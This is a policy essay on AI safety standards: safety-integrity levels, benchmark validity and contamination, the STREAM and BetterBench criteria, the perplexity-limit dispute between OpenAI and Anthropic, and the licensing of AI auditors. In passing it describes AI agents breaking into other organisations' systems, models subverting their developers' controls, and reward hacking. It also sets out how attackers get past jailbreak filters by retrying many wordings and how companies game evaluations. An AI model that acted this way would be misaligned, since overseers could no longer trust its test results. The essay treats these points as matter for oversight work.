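A parent standard for general-purpose models could do the same. It could set the vocabulary, the contents of a safety case, how independent assessors must be, and the rules for retesting after an update. Separate standards could then cover models that write software or advise patients. The parent standard would not have to get everything right at first, because the standards body could learn from the sectors, as the IEC has learned from carmakers.

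The family also offers a way to divide responsibility. Makers of industrial controllers sell certified components with a safety manual, and the engineers who install them analyse the hazards of their own plant. A model developer could supply a similar manual, and a hospital could analyse the hazards of its intended use.

The main objection is that although IEC 61508 doesn't specify a use, anyone who applies it must first define the particular equipment it will cover and list that equipment's hazards. An integrity level belongs to a specific safety function, so nobody could assign one to a general-purpose model as a whole. Representative testing is no easier, because nobody knows what mix of requests a model will receive next year. A manual helps careful users such as hospitals, but some of the gravest risks come from people who want to cause harm and will ignore it.

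A supporter could reply that safeguards have a fixed job even when the model does not. Harrow, the imaginary AI company, might set a target for the filter that blocks requests for help with cyber-attacks. Suppose the filter misses one harmful request in 1,000. That failure rate would be very good for a shutdown system that a plant needs once every two years. But an attacker can try 1,000 different wordings in an afternoon. If each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting past the filter, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse that wording and share it with others.

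Integrity levels suit accidents better than attacks. A company could reasonably set a failure rate for the control that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files by mistake, provided the agent does a stable, well-described job. For deliberate misuse, the company would need evidence about how much effort an attack would take, which a failure rate does not measure.

The strongest case is for a parent standard that takes its order of work, independent assessment and rules on updates from IEC 61508 but omits the four safety integrity levels (SILs). Calling a model "SIL 3" would suggest that somebody had measured its failure rate, but nobody can yet define the test conditions. A good safety record would not justify the label either. ISO and IEC caution in Guide 51 that a product with few or no recorded accidents is not necessarily low-risk.

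## Standards for the tests and benchmarks of machine learning

Harrow, the imaginary AI company, puts a model in its critical tier if the model can break into five of 20 simulated networks. Harrow could weaken that rule without changing its wording by making the networks harder to break into. Holding the company to its limit therefore also requires rules for the test, covering what the networks contain, which tools the model gets and how many attempts count.

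An AI model's score on a test depends on dozens of decisions that outsiders usually can't see, while the fuse test for plugs involves far fewer choices. Many AI tests are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method that researchers share to compare models.

### Four ways a score can mislead

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. A multiple-choice exam on laboratory methods may show that a model knows a lot of biology, but not that it could help a beginner rescue a failed experiment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that the answer options can also contain clues. Results on multiple-choice tests may also correlate poorly with results on open questions.

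A test is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model might pass 62 tasks today and 57 tomorrow. Human graders add to the variation when they disagree about what counts as a pass.

Contamination happens when test material gets into a model's training data. A model that has seen the answers might pass 90 of 100 published questions but only 60 of 100 new ones of equal difficulty. A benchmark's creators can put a unique string of characters in its files so that model developers can find the files and remove them from training data. But *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that they can't make developers look for the string. Keeping the questions secret is safer. NIST, the American standards institute, has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with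 models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Mistakes in a test can occasionally help reveal contamination. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without having seen the answers. A score of 99% would suggest that the model had learned the wrong answers along with the right ones.

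Gaming a test means changing the score without changing the ability it measures. Suppose a developer makes ten variants of a model, each with a 62% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. On average, the best variant will score about 69 and the worst about 54, by luck. A company advertising its model would publish the 69, but if the tasks measured a dangerous ability, it would rather publish the 54. It could also test the model only with its safeguards on, when it would look less dangerous than after somebody had got around them.

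### Rules for benchmarks and for reports

BetterBench was an early attempt to set general criteria for benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and drew up 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Benchmark developers should, for example, define the ability they are testing, explain how the tasks reflect it, give human and random scores for comparison, and supply the code.

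The team then scored 24 benchmarks, giving each between 0 and 15 points per criterion. For 14 of them, the benchmark's creators had neither run the same model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results. MMLU scored lowest, averaging 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, averaged 11. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality, and the British government's testing software included both.

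Those scores are now mostly of historical interest. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results, presumably because the best models have reached its ceiling. Newer tests face the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The criteria have stayed useful longer than the scores, but they have a large gap. Reuel and colleagues did not judge whether each benchmark measured what its developers claimed, because that would have required experts in every field concerned. They also gave every criterion equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as a clear definition of the ability being tested.

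STREAM, published in August 2025, sets rules for the reports that companies issue with new models. Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the testers built and graded the test, how they got the model to show what it can do (elicitation), the model's results, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation. A reviewer marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The report itself must contain the required information, even if the benchmark's authors have published it elsewhere.

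One of the most useful criteria requires a company to state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it decided this before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an easy multiple-choice test on which a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, because the real task is harder than the test.

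STREAM also lets a company leave hazardous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms this in the report. The standard applies only to the reporting, so a company can satisfy it with a badly flawed test as long as readers get enough information to see the flaws.

### What NIST and ISO are writing

In January 2026, a centre within NIST issued AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for tests that a computer can run and score automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft.

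In August NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, which helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on one test for everyone, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital could learn more from a test built around its own work than from a general one, but if every hospital built its own, the results would be hard to compare.

Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) also offers guidance, from an international network of government AI institutes. It does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, or attempts to break a model's safeguards. It refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft, for the special problems of testing AI agents. It therefore leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know after the agent incidents of summer 2026.

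ISO and the IEC are working on a more formal document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, meant to cover the design of benchmarks and the assessment of generative AI, including deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. It was still in development around late 2025, when MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, described its part in the drafting. Two other parts of the series had reached the publication stage, and both cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples. The consortium has plenty of relevant experience, but it would also benefit from a definition of a good benchmark that its own benchmarks meet.

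At a February 2026 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that regulation already refers to standards that do not yet exist. Lee Wan Sie, a Singaporean official, hoped to get testing methods through ISO within a year. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expected standards for the testing process to last, although the tests themselves would have to change with the models.

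### Sixty-two tasks out of 100

Suppose Harrow replaces its 20 networks with 100 hacking tasks and sets its limit at 70%. It then reports that a new model passes 62. If the tasks are a fair sample of a larger set and the results are independent, the approximate 95% confidence interval is:

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 0.62 ± 0.095

The model's true pass rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 52.5% to 71.5%. Since that range includes 70%, the test has not shown that the model is below Harrow's limit. At the same observed pass rate, Harrow would need about 142 tasks to bring the top of the range down to 70%.

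The range is even wider if the tasks are not independent. Suppose they come from 20 networks with five tasks each, and a model that gets into a network usually completes all five. Harrow then has little more information than 20 independent tasks would give it, and the range widens to about 41–83%.

Another report from NIST, AI 800-3, offers statistical methods for problems of this kind and applies them to 22 models. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that type. Running the same 100 tasks again would give Harrow a better estimate of the model's accuracy on those tasks, but Harrow would need new tasks to learn much more about its accuracy on all tasks of that type.

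A confidence interval also does not show how Harrow ran the test. STREAM's first version does not cover hacking, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. Under similar rules, Harrow would have to add the following details, any of which could change the conclusion.

| What Harrow must add | What it might disclose | How that changes the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and safeguards | The model refused 15 of the tasks it failed | It passed 62 of the 85 tasks it tried, or 73%, which is over the limit |
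| Tools | The model could write commands but not run them | Attackers can run commands, so the score is probably too low |
| Number of attempts | One per task, although the model can solve 20 of the failed tasks one time in ten | Nine more attempts at each would add about 12 passes, for a score of 74 |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers spent an afternoon on it | A determined attacker would probably get more out of the model |
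| Human baseline | Professional hackers with the same tools and time passed 40 | The model may be dangerous even below the limit |

Most of these disclosures would make the model look more dangerous, because testers can easily get a low score by not trying very hard. This is why the EU code requires testers to have at least the skill and tools of a likely attacker. Some details could make the model look less dangerous. If the engineers had spent weeks refining their prompts on the same 100 tasks, the model might do worse on new ones. If beginners passed 60 tasks without any AI, the tasks would be too easy to show much about the model.

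The number of attempts a test should count depends on the risk. A test of misuse should count repeated attempts, because attackers can keep trying, while a single run is more informative about accidents.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids many of these choices because it involves no tasks. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and perplexity measures how well it does so. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, for which lower is better. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

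In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's results on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and a later model that began solving important open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's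 loss curve and praised OpenAI's openness, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The measure's greatest strength is reliability, because the same model run on the same text gives nearly the same number, without graders or repeated attempts. This makes it useful for tracking one company's progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data that its loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this acceleration is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it is, but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

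Comparing models from different companies is harder, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, with a total loss of 8. If one model divides the line into ten tokens and the other into eight, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve that problem, but each company also tests its models on its own private code. Kaplan therefore considers only the slopes of the curves comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

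An outside body could keep a secret sample of text and run every company's models on it. That would make the scores easier to compare, protect the sample from contamination and let somebody check the figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders can't now verify OpenAI's numbers. The sample would still favour companies whose training data resembled it.

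The measure does worst on validity. Perplexity reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. It misses most of what the model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards it for completing tasks. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on an index of ability that Anthropic uses. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

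| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki defends the limit by arguing that unexpected abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that later training draws them out. But if developers can draw out so much more from models with nearly the same loss, a limit on loss alone still lets them make models much more capable. Kaplan's index is also an imperfect measure, because developers can train their models to do well on the kinds of benchmarks it uses.

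Kaplan notes that companies can also game perplexity by changing their training methods or the format of the test. Under an agreed limit they would want a worse score, so a company close to the limit might train on less code and remain just as capable at everything else. It could also obey the limit honestly and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue reward instead of doing what its developers want.

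The proposal also lacks the thresholds that STREAM would require. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but did not set a first limit or a date. Pachocki also did not specify the milestone that would let developers go further, or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

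Perplexity is therefore worth publishing as a trend but is too weak to serve as a limit by itself. The two companies' positions are closer than the dispute suggests. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Kaplan would combine several measures, including ability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. They still have to agree on how much weight to give perplexity and what to do when the measures give conflicting results.

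### A good test of the wrong risk

Rules for tests can make results comparable. If two imaginary companies, Harrow and Linden, ran the same tasks with the same tools and number of attempts, a regulator could compare their scores. Disclosure rules would also help outsiders notice if Harrow's engineers had spent only an afternoon on elicitation.

Rules of this kind cannot ensure that a company tests the right risk. Harrow could get full marks under STREAM for its 100 hacking tasks without learning whether its model helps beginners carry out attacks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

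A test can also miss risks that appear only when people start using the model. For example, a model that passes a medical exam may still do harm in a hospital where tired staff accept its answers without checking them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite an argument that new evaluation standards mostly cover how a model behaves, not how it interacts with the people and systems around it. They recommend that a finding apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluators examined.

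STREAM partly addresses the problem by making companies name the threat each test is about, which helps readers see what is missing. The EU code goes further by naming four risks that every company must examine. Both rely on somebody having anticipated the risk. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear as loss approaches 0.70, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

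## Standards for the auditors of AI companies

Harrow, the imaginary AI company, could follow every rule for reporting its hacking test even if no other organisation had run the test or judged the result. An auditor is an outsider who checks such work. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an auditor that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI systems or companies. California passed a law on IVOs in September 2026, and Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside groups work inside the company.

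### Company, auditor and approving body

Like plug testing, AI auditing needs three layers: the AI company, its auditor and a body that approves auditors. Each layer needs rules on six subjects. The table draws mainly on Kalkar and colleagues and on *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI company | Auditor | Approving body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Staff who can explain the systems | Expertise in the particular risk, such as hacking | Inspectors who can recognise a weak audit |
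| Independence | Little or no say in who audits it | No shares in the company and no other business with it | Funding that companies and auditors can't withhold |
| Access | A duty to share models and records and let staff talk | Secure handling of what it sees | Power to inspect the auditor's files |
| Method | Records that an outsider can check | A plan written before testing starts | Evidence that approved methods work |
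| Publication | A right to protect secrets but not to change conclusions | A statement of what it could not check | Published results of its inspections |
| Liability | Penalties for misleading the auditor | Consequences for careless work | A way to appeal against its decisions |

Under the proposal from Kalkar and colleagues, an auditor would write down its question, methods and required evidence before starting the audit. A company that objected to a request would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The auditor could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, Harrow might pass an audit by withholding the records that would have made it fail. The company and the approving body would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter statement of the audit's scope, result and limits.

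Liability is harder to get right. If people could sue an auditor for every danger it missed, few auditors would take the work, but an auditor with complete immunity would have less reason to be careful. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would let people sue IVOs only for wilful misconduct, not for carelessness.

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. One condition is that people should not take part in an evaluation if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company being evaluated. AEF-1 is a meta-standard, but it has no approving body.

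### Certifiers and accountants as models

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers, which bars them from advising clients on the management systems they certify. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against both standards. The weakness of this system is that the certificate covers a company's procedures, not the safety of its models.

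American law regulates financial auditors more forcefully. After the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Accounting firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, which writes auditing standards, inspects a selection of each firm's audits, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. It inspects the firms with the most clients every year. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the board's standards and budget. Listed companies must pay a fee towards the board's costs, but each still pays its own auditor. The Act also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

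The comparison between financial auditing and AI auditing fails in several ways. Accountants check figures against detailed, accepted rules and can trace many of the figures to an invoice or a bank statement. An AI auditor has to judge what a model might do in untested conditions. Last year's accounts also don't change, whereas leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, according to a count that Kalkar and colleagues cite.

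An accounting firm can choose among thousands of listed companies, but an auditor of the most capable AI models has few possible clients and may lose much of its income if one leaves. Qualified AI evaluators are also scarce, and many have worked with the people they assess or share friends and opinions with them. Kalkar and colleagues worry that auditors who think like the developers will overlook the same risks.

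### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a more radical design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), in which private regulators compete for companies' business under government supervision. It works in five steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate, and must show that their methods would achieve that outcome.
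3. The law requires each AI company to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but lets the company choose which one.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and checks that its clients follow them.
5. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator that misses the target.

Suppose the government decides that no model on sale may make it much easier for beginners to carry out cyber-attacks. One regulator might require trials with beginners, which the imaginary company Linden already runs. Another might let Harrow, the other imaginary company, skip the trials if it monitors its customers closely. Each regulator could revise its rules within weeks and pay specialists more than a ministry can. Over time, the government could see which approach worked better.

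The design depends on the fifth step. A government can compare two regulators by counting their clients' car crashes, but this doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a strict regulator and a lenient one would have the same clean record until the disaster. For the gravest AI risks, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, and private regulators were supposed to spare it most of that work.

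IVOs borrow the licensing step from this design but generally cannot write binding rules for companies. The California Senate Rules Committee (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, as the source of California's bill. California's final law keeps another small part of the idea by having each applicant propose its own tests and methods.

### An audit oversight board

An oversight board would instead write the rules for audits and inspect the auditors who apply them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental protection. It concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers to account, and recommended supporting institutions, including a board to oversee auditors. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim and colleagues, 2024) argued that publishing audit standards without such a board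 could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply and soon go out of date. It called for a permanent board to keep revising audit methods, and for audits that cover a model's whole development.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also propose four assurance levels, which show how much an auditor had to take on trust. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Level 2 requires more access and covers the whole company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Each audit would list its assumptions, and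 its findings would lapse once those no longer held.

The inspections could work much as Kalkar and colleagues suggest. The board would examine a random sample of audits, along with high-stakes ones and any that had drawn credible complaints. If Harrow's auditor had reached a conclusion its evidence didn't support, it would have to redo the work at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it couldn't take new clients while the board reviewed its status.

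A single board makes audits easier to compare, but having several competing private regulators spreads the risk of a bad standard. The board still seems better when the risk is a rare catastrophe, because it can identify a careless auditor by reading the auditor's files before any harm occurs. It could also approve several competing methods, which would keep much of the benefit of a market.

AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body, according to CNN's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that industry fund it and government oversee it, as with FINRA, which regulates American brokers. The body would test models before their release as well as set standards, so it would do some of the auditors' work. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

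### The law in December 2026

Illinois compels companies to hire auditors but has nobody to approve them, while California and Connecticut provide for approved auditors that no company has to hire. The federal proposals would combine the two, but Congress has passed neither. Kalkar and colleagues describe the following measures:

| Measure | Status | Who designates auditors | Standard | Must companies use them? |
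|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028; auditors propose their own methods | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five in a pilot | Risk standards set by the state | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Nobody | The company's duties under the Act, including its own framework | Yes, large developers, yearly from 2028 |
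| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Nobody; the law orders a study | None | No |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney General | Sufficiently rigorous methods for risks the auditor chooses | No |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Catastrophic risks | The draft provides for audits twice a year |
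| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Whether companies mitigate catastrophic risks; CAISI would write evaluation frameworks | Yes, very large developers, twice a year |

The Californian law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), consists mostly of instructions to the state agency. By 2028 the agency must write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, for instance after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The company being assessed can't control the IVO, but may pay it at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

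According to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the law would have had a new commission write minimum audit standards based on legal requirements, and more advanced ones based on emerging best practice. The final law leaves out the commission. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register that AI auditors must join by 2029.

A company might still hire an IVO voluntarily, because an audit could help it in court. Under SB 813, the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from AI. In Connecticut, passing an assessment also gives a company some supporting evidence in civil cases.

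Illinois's law follows those of California and New York in requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the company. According to the law firm Akerman, the auditor checks whether the developer is following its own stated protocols. Harrow could therefore set its threshold at ten networks instead of five and pass the audit if it kept to ten. The law still improves on California's earlier one, which has no regular check on whether companies keep their promises.

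Kalkar and colleagues summarise a survey from Virginia's study. Respondents found independent verification organisations (IVOs) useful mainly where AI could cause severe or irreversible harm, or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated combining IVOs with other checks at least as highly as using IVOs alone.

### When the company pays the auditor

Auditors who compete for clients have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors trusted the ratings, which hid how risky the mortgages behind the securities were. California's ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result of the audit doesn't remove this incentive, because a company can reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

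A licence that the state can revoke helps deter lenient audits, but it helps less when the auditor has few clients. Suppose an auditor has five AI companies as clients, including Harrow. Each pays $3 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep them all for five years, so each client is worth $15 million. If the auditor reports that Harrow's safeguards are inadequate, Harrow will leave. If it wrongly approves them and an inspector finds out, it will lose its licence and all five clients, worth $75 million. The auditor therefore expects to lose less revenue by approving the safeguards unless the chance of discovery is above 20%.

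If an auditor would lose one of its n equal clients by reporting honestly, but would lose its licence and all n clients if caught reporting dishonestly, it has a financial reason to be honest only when the chance of being caught is above 1/n. For an accounting firm with 100 clients that is 1%, so even occasional inspections can keep it honest. An auditor with one client would lose that client either way, so the threat of losing its licence gives it almost no extra reason to be honest. Real auditors also care about the truth and their reputations, but it would be unwise to rely on that alone.

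Kalkar and colleagues propose to break the link with a compulsory fund. AI companies would pay fees into it, and an independent administrator would choose the auditor and pay it for completing agreed stages of work, regardless of its findings. Harrow could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but couldn't choose a more lenient one. Part of the fund would pay for repeat audits and investigations of incidents, and neither the companies nor the original auditors could veto these.

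Having an administrator choose each company's auditor is probably the strongest remedy, and also the most expensive. It needs a law, several new institutions and an administrator who can tell good auditors from bad ones. Auditors might then try to please the administrator, and a poor choice of auditor would be harder to correct because the company couldn't switch. British financial regulation has a simpler arrangement, in which the regulator can appoint an expert reviewer and make the firm pay. That works only if the regulator knows when it needs a review and whom to ask.

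Other remedies let the company choose its auditor but restrict that choice. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop auditors from selling advice on how to fix the problems they find. These rules are easy to write, but each reduces an already small supply of auditors. A waiting period, for instance, keeps out engineers who have just left an AI company and know best where to look for problems.

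An auditor can also refuse payment from the company and rely on donations. This removes one kind of pressure, but the company still controls the auditor's access, and donors have their own views about which risks matter.

### Licences before methods

A more basic objection is that governments are preparing to license people for work that nobody yet knows how to do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, said it was very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who led the BetterBench study, said evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. On this view, a state licence would make weak evidence look official, and buyers would become less cautious as companies advertised their audits. A licence might also protect established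 auditors and their methods from competitors with better methods.

One reply is that much of an audit needs no new science. An auditor can rely mostly on ordinary auditing and security skills to check whether Harrow ran the tests it promised, whether the safeguards in its framework were switched on, and who could copy its model weights.

Another reply is to introduce licensing requirements in stages. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what an approving body can verify now, such as expertise, quality management and control of conflicts of interest. They would require validated methods later, once researchers had shown what each method can detect. Each licence would cover particular kinds of work, so an auditor approved to assess school tutoring software couldn't automatically assess hacking tools. Auditors would also have to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question.

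Waiting also has a drawback, because companies keep releasing models and judging their own safety in the meantime. Outsiders may never develop good auditing methods without inside access to the systems.

These replies justify licensing auditors, but not letting them certify a model as safe. An auditor can reasonably report that Harrow followed its framework, or that testers with a stated amount of time and access found no way around its filter. SB 813 tries to keep people from concluding that an audited model is safe by requiring the agency to announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but most customers will see the company's advertisement and not the agency's website.

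### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered access to independent evaluators without waiting for them to be licensed. In September 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised them "employee-like access".

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026). In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds.

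On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Their assignments vary a good deal:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
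- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

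Transluce itself says this is not employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Illinois will require auditors to check.

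The companies and the evaluators have also argued about publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without it. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, saying that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

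Companies have reason to keep their training methods confidential, because an evaluator who has seen them may work for a rival next. But readers may need the same details to judge a risk. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI handles this conflict fairly well. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The agreement's rule on interviews is weaker, because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

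Evaluators have published unwelcome findings under voluntary arrangements. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see what had changed.

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's comments had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also told Reuters that the fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after an incident had shaped some of their decisions about the report. This fear can give a company influence over a report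 even if it has no right to edit it.

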